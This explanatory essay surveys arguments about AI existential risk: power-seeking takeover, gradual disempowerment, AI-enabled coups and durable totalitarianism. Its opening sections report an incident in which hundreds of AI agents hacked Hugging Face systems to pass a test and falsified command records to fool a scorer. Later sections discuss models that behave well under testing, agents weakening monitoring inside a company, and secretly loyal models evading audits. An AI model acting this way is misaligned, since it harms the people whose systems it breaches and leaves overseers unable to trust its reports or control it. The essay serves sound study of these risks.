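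This is quite close to what Bostrom and Carlsmith described. The agents had the mundane goal of passing a test, and in pursuing it they acquired access to other people's computers, information, allies and ways of falsifying records. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

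However, the agents did not behave exactly as the theory predicts. To get results that would help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. Carlsmith's argument can partly explain this, since a system may have reason to protect others that share its goal. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", which seems more habitual than calculated.

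The investigators found falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, and the agents' stated reason was to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, taking the cheating known six months earlier as the starting point, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is an impression, not a measurement. Cotra fears that a group of agents could keep itself running in secret inside an AI company, bring in newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of how the company builds its next systems, which governments and armies might by then depend on. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The later steps depend on a chain of further forecasts.

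The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the investigation shows them trying to hold power permanently. They made little effort to hide from people, and the investigators found no plan for after the test. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

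The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to a period ending on July 13, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and they had to rely heavily on another OpenAI model, which had also taken part, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The company published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the investigators had not seen it and did not check its claims.

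The test may have encouraged the behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader said that perhaps 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to exploit as instructed, and that impossible tasks are a well-known way to provoke cheating. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

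### Where the chain could break

Companies could avoid this risk by not building planners at all. A firm could automate its strategy with separate tools for predicting earnings, drafting plans and checking whether the plans are legal, with people making the decisions in between. Carlsmith thought this possible and warned that claims about which abilities a task requires have a poor record. A counterargument is that people would slow this arrangement down, so firms would be tempted to remove them. Developers now sell agents, which makes it much less plausible that companies will choose not to build planners, though governments could still require something like this arrangement.

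Alignment may also be easier than the argument assumes. A system can be safe without perfect goals if it behaves acceptably in the situations it meets. Developers can train it not to seek power, test it before release and limit what it can reach. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously enough to give the alignment premise a probability of only 40%. But a system with long-range goals would have a reason to behave well during tests and wait to pursue those goals later. The July agents make this worry more concrete, because they reasoned about what an examiner would see and tried to change it. They were also caught, and investigators got much of their evidence from the agents' visible reasoning.

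Dung adds that many organisations will eventually be able to build very powerful AI, and that a single failure could be enough. Optimists answer that the first well-aligned systems could help contain misaligned ones. Dung accepts that this might happen, but only if the first developer is careful, alignment methods tested on weaker systems still work on stronger ones, and the aligned systems are strong enough to stop the others.

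Another objection is that AI systems might be messy in the way people are, with many competing drives and habits that can stop them from pursuing a goal to the end. Dung replies that current training methods seem to favour systems that single-mindedly pursue whatever their developers reward. This is doubtful, because developers reward behaviour and do not directly control the goals that a system acquires. The Hugging Face agents looked fairly messy. Readers of the report noted that one agent refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious, and that another, which had helped to start the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people. But the scruples of a few agents among hundreds did not stop the attack, so messiness offers less protection when many agents act together.

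Some philosophers doubt the final premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, because very intelligent machines might come to see what is right and act on it. Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't rely on this. A program built to lose at chess gets better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, rather than starting to try to win.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from serious damage to permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage is about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, and humanity would survive it. People also learn from disasters. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and most countries have not pursued human cloning. Carlsmith expected similar corrections as AI failures became more serious, and thought they would more likely than not prevent total disempowerment even after a trillion-dollar failure. But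 the corrections could come too late if AI improved very quickly, or if safe systems cost so much more that careful developers fell behind.

OpenAI made the first large correction after the July attack, when it deactivated the main model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. Such measures depend on people noticing the problem, and Cotra fears that a future group of agents would put as much effort into deceiving human investigators as the group in the July attack put into deceiving a scorer.

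## The argument that people could lose influence without any takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could end up as powerless as after a takeover even if every AI system did what its operator asked. For example, a company might replace its bookkeepers with software because it is cheaper, and a ministry might let an AI model draft its regulations because it is faster. Nobody involved plans to reduce people's influence, but after enough such decisions people have little say in how the economy or the government works.

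### Six claims

The paper builds its argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the results may drift away from what they want.
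4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did, which makes the harm worse.
5. The systems affect one another. A rich industry can buy favourable laws, for example, and the laws then make it richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become disempowered, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

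In support of the first claim, 80,000 Hours points out that humanity has grown far more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution. The paper is more cautious about the third claim, that systems "might" drift once they need people less, than about the sixth, that disempowerment is likely if many of them drift badly. The conclusion therefore depends on many systems drifting badly, and most of the paper gives reasons why that could happen.

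### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People exercise explicit control when they act to change what an institution does, for instance by voting out a government or moving their money to another bank. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' dependence on people, whether or not those people intend to change anything. A government that wants to arrest its critics needs clerks to compile the lists, officers to make the arrests and guards for the prisons, and any of them may refuse, warn a friend or work slowly. An employer who needs healthy, literate staff has a reason to tolerate taxes for clinics and schools.

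Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. This also makes its contribution hard to judge. It may well support explicit control. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because the army and the civil service would otherwise stop obeying. A government that automated both could ignore the result more easily, even if electoral law stayed the same.

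But dependence hasn't always protected people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, and many early factories depended on children. Work has given people influence mainly where they could withhold it, by striking or by leaving for a rival employer. Implicit alignment is therefore better understood as bargaining power, which laws and weapons can weaken even while the work remains necessary. This makes the second claim more modest, but a problem remains because people whose work nobody needs gain nothing by withholding it.

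### The economy, culture and the state

People matter in today's economy because firms need their work, pay them for it, and make what they are willing to buy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete for almost all mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise find. A firm that kept relying on people would face rivals with lower costs and faster decisions. Employers and students who expected this might also invest less in human skills, which would make people even less competitive.

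As wages shrank, most people would spend less, and a larger share of what the economy produces would go to automated companies buying chips, electricity and machine parts from one another. Total output could still grow quickly. The companies might still have human owners who could in principle direct them. In that case power would be concentrated among the owners, and humanity as a whole would lose influence only if they lost control too. 80,000 Hours describes one way that might happen, in which a board tries to go against the advice of its AI systems and the share price plummets because the systems had a far better strategy. Losses like this would deter most boards from overruling their systems again.

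Companies are still a long way from this. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies. Workers there spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, and the researchers found no consistent change in the skills required. Supervisors keep real influence as long as they can tell when a system is wrong and have the authority to stop it. A later section examines the evidence on how far people's economic influence depends on their work.

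Culture, in the paper's broad sense, includes beliefs and customs as well as films and songs. People invent it, pass it on and decide what to imitate. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would eventually have no one left to spread it, though it could do great harm first, as history's murderous ideologies did. AI systems can now write, compose, recommend and converse, so they could take over much of this inventing and passing on. Media companies competing for attention have a strong reason to let them, and AI companions are available at any hour.

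Cultural drift would mean that stories, fashions and political ideas spread because they suited recommendation software or the companies behind it, regardless of their effect on people. Eventually AI systems might develop much of culture by exchanging material with one another. This part of the argument is very hard to test because culture shapes what people want. If a culture led people to love it, it would satisfy their preferences and so count as well aligned on the paper's definition. Anyone who considers that a loss has to add a standard for how people should form their preferences, perhaps that they would have accepted the process if they had understood it beforehand.

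States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives rulers a reason to offer something in return. AI could meet much of this need. A state could tax AI profits, fight with drones, and use software to decide benefit claims and watch for unrest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented, a worry political scientists already have about states that rely on oil revenue. Elections might carry on as before, but if officials no longer understood the systems running public services well enough to change them, a newly elected government would have very little to decide.

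### How a loss in one area spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to defend their influence in another. They are responding to the objection that people would notice the loss and use the state to protect their place in the economy.

Freight companies in some country replace their drivers and dispatchers with AI. The drivers lose their wages and the power to stop deliveries by striking. The treasury collects less tax from wages and more from freight profits, so ministers give more weight to what the companies want. When the former drivers campaign for a law reserving some of the work for people, the companies spend part of their new profits on lobbying and on AI-written articles, tailored to each reader, correctly warning that the law would raise food prices. Parliament drops the bill, partly for fear that the companies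 will move abroad, and the companies automate their warehouses too. By the next dispute, the companies are richer, and their opponents have less money and can threaten fewer strikes.

Kulveit and colleagues offer the analogy of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to gain political and cultural influence. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted advertising and banned smoking in restaurants. They could do this because plenty of doctors, lawyers and voters didn't depend on tobacco for a living. Gradual disempowerment might leave fewer people with that independence, because AI would be changing medicine, law and politics at the same time as freight.

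A feedback loop does not always run out of control. Suppose each unit of influence people lose causes them to lose *r* more units in the next round. If *r* is below 1, an initial loss of one unit grows to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) units, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. The paper doesn't estimate anything like *r*, and as EconoTimes notes, it gives no probability or timetable. Some reactions would lower *r*. For example, large numbers of people who had lost their jobs might vote for whoever promised to reverse the change, as long as votes still counted. Losing skills would raise *r*, because a country with no one left who could run its freight system by hand could not easily take the work back.

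### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may be better off than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need to live.

Suppose people receive 60 units of income in an economy of 100, and AI then expands the economy to 10,000 units while people's income rises to 300. They are five times as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 3%, and most companies can now ignore what people want to buy. They would live comfortably as long as prices held, but they would be bidding against automated industries for land, water and electricity, as in the free market of robots that Moravec imagined. If that competition raised the price of necessities tenfold, people could buy only half as much of them as they could at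 the start. A government could prevent this by reserving farmland or by rationing, but people with a 3% share might not have enough influence to make it do so.

The paper then extends its argument to extinction. People need large amounts of farmland, clean water and energy, and an economy that no longer responded to them might use these up or spoil them. The loss would be permanent and worldwide, so no unaffected country could take people in. Kulveit and colleagues say that this "could plausibly" lead to extinction. Their caution is justified, because small groups with their own land might survive where most people could not, and keeping everyone alive might cost a vast machine economy well under 1% of its output. For people to die out, whoever or whatever controlled that economy would have to be unwilling to spend even this much, or unable to arrange it. The argument for lasting relative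 disempowerment is much easier to defend.

### Earlier versions by Christiano and Critch

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), described this kind of slow catastrophe before Kulveit and colleagues did. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can find out by trial and error what will make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning is extremely good at trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals. Police forces, for instance, might get better at reducing complaints and reported crimes, and eventually do it by hiding failures and intimidating the people who complain.

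People would correct the measures for a while, until that work also became too complicated for them and had to be automated. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, because people really would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone could see that control had been lost. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The same essay describes a faster ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. They would stop cooperating during a war or a natural disaster, when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once.

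Christiano argued that both endings might happen if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues drop that condition, which makes their claim much stronger. A later section covers the dispute over whether well-aligned systems could prevent the loss.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, moved attention from individual AI systems to the competition between the companies using them. In Critch's main story, firms adopt AI management software, and those that don't fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade with one another and need less and less from anyone outside. Critch calls this network a "production web". The companies sell excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators who judge them by their effect on consumers can't show any harm. By the time people agree that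 the companies' objectives don't include human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies go on to exhaust resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand proper reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the strict ones give way. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going whoever is in front and even if one member wanders off for a while. Fixing a single company or AI system would therefore achieve little, so Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safer. However, the retellings are less independent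 than they look, because Critch assumes in all of them that governments eventually fall behind. They show that many routes lead to disaster if regulation fails, but not that regulation will fail.

### When harms pile up into a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another slow route that is easily confused with gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligence causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

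Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" in 2040. Manipulation by AI assistants and fake videos has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Governments of every kind watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and two rival blocs have split the world economy between them. None of these conditions would end civilization by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and people who have learned to distrust everything they read don't believe official instructions. Governments are too busy at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts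 grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a datable event causes institutions to stop working for everyone, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may go on working very efficiently while doing less and less for people, and no single event need mark the change. The two dangers also call for different precautions. Backup power, independent networks and plans for emergency cooperation would make a collapse less likely, but they would do nothing to stop a gradual loss of influence. They might even entrench it, since people would find it harder to interrupt an automated economy that could survive any shock.

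Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why none would ever recover. Most economies recovered after the pandemic, partly because countries could share research and vaccines. The perfect storm scenario convincingly describes a global catastrophe, but the claim that it would be permanent needs a separate argument.

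Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and proposes a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. It is still unclear which early signals they should look for. The accumulative account is nevertheless useful because it connects two groups of researchers who often work apart. People who study surveillance or disinformation usually treat these as social problems, and people who study extinction tend to set them aside. If Kasirzadeh is right, both groups are studying parts of one process. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* draws heavily on the distinction to argue that the debate has considered too few ways in which AI could become an existential threat.

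### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments and researchers begin by measuring the problem, tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces and how widely officials use it to make policy and law. They also discuss requiring human oversight, limiting AI autonomy in selected areas and taxing revenue from AI. To strengthen people's position, they propose more robust democratic procedures and AI "delegates" that would represent human interests while keeping up with other AI systems. For the longer term, they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how a whole society of people, institutions and machines could keep serving human values.

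Some of these remedies would conflict with one another. A tax on AI revenue could slow the replacement of workers and help support them, but it would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such income will make governments less responsive. Paying the money directly to citizens, under a rule that ministers couldn't easily change, might reduce this danger. Human oversight has a weakness too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in an August 2026 paper that EconoTimes also describes, argue that users who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Delegates would protect people only if people could tell how well the delegates represented them.

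Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that restrictions would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, that companies would look for ways around them, and that they might not work well without broad international cooperation. They leave open what level of AI influence should prompt action and how anyone would know whether it had worked. They conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that there are no good proposals so far, and thinks people are unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control the future. The lack of a plan is a reason for more research, but it is little evidence of how likely the danger is.

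### From research paper to news story

The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest meetings in AI research, published a version of the paper in July 2025 under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view rather than report an experiment, so its acceptance shows that reviewers found the argument worth debating. That same month, several of its authors helped organize a workshop in Vancouver on whether any society could be both good and stable after AGI. Another workshop on life after AGI followed in San Diego in December.

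In August 2025, co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had led a team at Anthropic, defended the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. The organisation now lists gradual disempowerment among the problems it recommends people consider working on. It says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and mentions that advanced AI might help people solve the problem if they avoided the other dangers.

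CBS News brought the idea to a much larger audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. A day later, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) quoted Jay Chooi, the founder of a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, as putting gradual disempowerment at "the very top of my list". Landymore writes mostly about personal habits, such as students who let chatbots think for them and hikers who got stranded after following an AI's route, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with institutions. Someone who never used a chatbot could still lose influence if employers and governments stopped needing people. In a country that still depended on its citizens, even someone who asked an AI about everything might keep a good deal of influence.

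## The argument that a few people could use AI to rule the rest

People could also lose their influence to other people. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The AI systems would obey their controllers, but everyone else could be left about as powerless as after an AI takeover.

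### The power to refuse

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. They formally commanded far more force than they needed, but commanders of the elite units chosen for the assault would not carry it out, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

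Plotters, like governments, depend on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse, and large plots are hard to keep secret. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. A plot with five members then has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while one with a hundred members has about a 13% chance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, points out that traditional coups require many human conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them.

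An army's power to refuse orders does not always protect democracy. In Chile, President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote in the congressional elections of March 1973, up from 36% in 1970. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, but the coup also shows why an elected leader might want an army of obedient machines. The political scientist Milan Svolik has explained why rulers both need and fear the institutions that use force for them. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), AI changes this problem by giving the state more capacity while making its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Obedient machines would make a coup by generals harder but make it easier for a president, or perhaps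 a supplier, to seize power.

AI could also make refusal less varied. Soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, but copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, despite occasional dissenters like those in the Hugging Face attack. A plotter can expect nearly every copy to help with a coup if the model's training allows it, but may not find even a small willing minority if the training makes the model refuse reliably. Automation could therefore preserve the power to refuse, but whoever trains the model would largely control that power.

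A plotter could seize power with automated forces before robots could replace all soldiers and police. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, so the danger would begin once automated units could take a capital and deter everyone else from intervening. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, and replacing them all would take robots that could patrol streets, repair vehicles and guard prisons.

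### Three routes to a coup

Political scientists often define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* observes that, under this definition, AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them is not enough to make an event a coup. The definition also excludes a president who stays in office by cancelling elections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the word more broadly, which is sensible because democracies today more often decay because leaders expand their own powers than because the military seizes power.

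Their first route is open loyalty to a leader. A head of government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey that leader personally. Each replacement may be justified by lower costs or fewer casualties, and the systems' obedience looks like a normal chain of command. It becomes clear that they obey the leader, rather than the office within the law, only when the leader gives an unlawful order. If a president tells a ministry to ignore a court ruling, human staff might resign, leak the order or stall, while AI systems might carry it out overnight.

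A plotter with no public office could use hidden loyalties instead. The head of an AI company, or an insider with enough access, could train a model to serve them secretly while appearing to serve its customers. The army would buy and test the model, and would believe it was in command until the model acted against it. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the model might also pass its hidden loyalty on to later ones. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question such models rarely detected the loyalty, but checks of the training data identified it much more reliably.

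The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. They could have it plan a political campaign, design weapons or break into other people's computers. Officials could do the same if a government ran the project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that cyber-attacks would be especially attractive because they can disable a country's military power and also give the attacker control of it.

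An early lead could also grow. If two economies both grow by 5% a year, one that starts 10% larger stays 10% larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, as it might if AI did the research that improved AI. If each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, then by the time the smaller economy has grown tenfold, the one that started 10% larger has grown a hundredfold and is eleven times its rival's size. This holds only if the leader doesn't run short of chips or energy first and rivals don't copy or steal its discoveries.

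Of the three routes, open loyalty needs the fewest unusual assumptions, since leaders have long tried to surround themselves with loyal followers. Hidden loyalties would matter most if governments bought many critical systems from one company without checking them independently. Exclusive access would be decisive only if one group got far ahead, because if several companies had similar models, the others could help governments defend against any one of them.

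### Rules, audits and divided control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid their systems from helping with coups, and to enforce the rule against their own executives as well as their customers. They also want companies to audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several other parties, so that no small group has sole access. For governments, they recommend principles for the official use of advanced AI, closer oversight of the companies developing it, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Under such principles, a military system might obey lawful orders from its commanders but refuse to fire on parliament, whoever gave the command.

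Dividing control resembles counterbalancing, an old precaution against coups in which a ruler keeps, say, a presidential guard separate from the army. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to block every way of recovering control. Suppose a country could stop a rogue president through its army, police or courts. The army runs on company A's software, the police use company B's, and the courts send their orders over company A's network. A president who controlled both companies could block all three safeguards. It is therefore more useful to trace what each institution or supplier depends on than to count them.

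Some companies have begun to write rules of this sort. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic. The rule replaces some of the protection that human refusal provides, as long as training makes the model follow it and nobody inside the company can secretly train a version without it.

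The following month, the US Defense Department and Anthropic disputed who should have the final say over how the military used Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Someone worried about a president with an obedient army might welcome Anthropic's refusal, but voters had not chosen the company's managers, and a government can usually look for a more compliant supplier. Legislation that bound every supplier and agency would be harder to evade, although a leader who controlled the legislature could change it.

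### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Many dictatorships fall within a few decades, so a successful coup need not ruin humanity's prospects. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether totalitarianism, a much worse kind of regime, could last. Totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used the rest to change how people behaved. A ruler served by machines might have less reason to change people's behavior, but also less reason to keep them healthy or educated.

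The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, Caplan notes in extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005). Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began to introduce a market economy. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky, in which case future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

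Caplan's explanation centres on succession:

1. A founder dies, and the regime survives only if the next leaders are equally committed.
2. The state needs contact with freer countries, or it will fall dangerously behind them.
3. That contact shows future leaders how much better people live elsewhere, which weakens their belief in the system.
4. Sooner or later a leader comes to power who relaxes the repression or reforms the economy.

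On this account, the weak point is the ruling party itself. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader summarizes Caplan's view as being that Soviet communism collapsed because the rulers after Stalin, culminating in Gorbachev, lost their nerve. This explanation probably gives too little weight to the officers in Moscow in 1991, who declined to carry out mass violence, a separate decision from Gorbachev's choice not to use it.

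Technology might close each of these exits. Longer lives would postpone succession. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could also put an AI system in charge of the army, the surveillance network and the state's cyber-defences, and instruct it to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator dies. Caplan's chapter, excerpted on Econlib, suggests that a regime might prevent internal reform by using genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the party, or even by breeding loyal citizens. Genes predict political attitudes far too weakly for such tests to work well on individuals. Using AI to monitor officials or replace them looks like a more practical way to keep reformers from rising.

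The example of freer countries would disappear if one regime ruled the world, through conquest or by capturing a world government (the political danger that worried Caplan most). AI might also let a country close its borders without falling behind. A dictator who could use AI to develop new weapons and medicines would depend less on scientists who read foreign journals and attend conferences abroad. But rivals could still defeat the country in a war if its weapons fell behind theirs.

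### Would such a regime really be permanent?

For a regime to have even a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, its risk of collapse would have to stay under about 0.07% a year. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. No past regime offers much evidence that such stability is achievable. The Soviet Union lasted about seven decades, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

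AI could make it much easier to preserve a ruler's instructions after the ruler dies. Human followers reinterpret a dead ruler's wishes, but a computer can store instructions exactly. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in a year, and the system repairs damaged copies from the majority. With three copies, the chance of losing two in the same year is about 0.03%. With five, the chance of losing three is about 0.001%, or roughly 1% over a thousand years. This method, a simple form of digital error correction, works only if the copies fail independently. It would also preserve any mistake in the original instructions, and it would not determine how the system should apply them to a situation the ruler had never imagined.

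Politics would be harder to stabilise. The regime would have to defeat or deter every rival, put down every rebellion and anticipate future inventions, some of which might help the resistance. A despot ruling the whole planet would also have no foreign enemy to blame, as a reader of the 2005 extracts pointed out. Caplan argues elsewhere that war helps dictators justify harsh rule at home, so removing the outside world may have drawbacks for the regime, although a despot could still invent traitors, as Stalin did.

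Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism arising over roughly the next century below 1%. It assumes that even if lasting control is technically possible and a dictator tries to achieve it, the dictator has only a 5% chance of success. Under that assumption, the overall estimate can't exceed 5%, however likely an attempt is. 80,000 Hours stresses that it is very uncertain about these numbers, and that the risk is low partly because it expects people to resist. A forecast that a regime will last for decades or longer seems much easier to defend than a forecast that it will be permanent.

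In the most durable version, an AI system might carry out a dead dictator's instructions for centuries, with no living person able to change them. Power would then no longer belong to a small group of people. Humanity as a whole would have lost its influence, even though the AI had never disobeyed anyone.

### Why obedient AI could make this danger worse

The three views disagree most sharply about what well-aligned AI would do.

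| View | Who gains power | Effect of well-aligned AI | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems with goals nobody intended | Removes the main cause | Alignment research, testing, containment |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no longer depend on people | May not prevent the loss | Monitoring AI's influence, limits on delegation, stronger democratic procedures |
| Power concentration | A small group of people | Helps whoever controls it, unless it refuses unlawful orders | Legal limits, audits for hidden loyalties, divided control |

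Progress on alignment could make would-be dictators more dangerous, because an AI system that ignored its instructions would be a poor tool for a coup. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" as a route to totalitarian rule, alongside open loyalties, secret loyalties and better surveillance. Aligning AI to a constitution or a body of law would help, but engineers would have to make a system that obeys its users most of the time and reliably refuses to help them seize power.

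A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check, so misaligned systems could very easily seize power for themselves. The participant added that if the systems instead handed power back to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

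The safeguards can also conflict. Someone who mainly fears AI takeover may want to keep the strongest models in one heavily guarded project, where as few people as possible can copy or modify them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent groups to have access, because a single project would give its leaders the advantage they would need for a coup. Governments could reduce the conflict by letting outsiders use and inspect a model without giving them a copy, but each additional group with access might still misuse the model or let it be stolen.

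## Futures studies that make governance the deciding factor

Many futures researchers think that how advanced AI turns out will depend largely on governance, meaning the laws, treaties, agencies and standards that people use to direct a technology. They think the same machines could free people from drudgery or leave them with no say in their own affairs, depending on what governments and companies do first. One question of governance is whether a single guarded project or several rival groups should hold the strongest models.

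### Scenarios and Delphi surveys

Futures research, or foresight, explores a range of possible futures so that people can prepare for more than the one they expect. Its best-known tool is the scenario, a detailed account of one way events could go, which need not be likely. A port authority might imagine one future in which the sea rises quickly and another in which trade collapses, then look for investments that would make sense in both. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers policymakers five scenarios for testing their plans, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast because it gives dates, which have since been revised.

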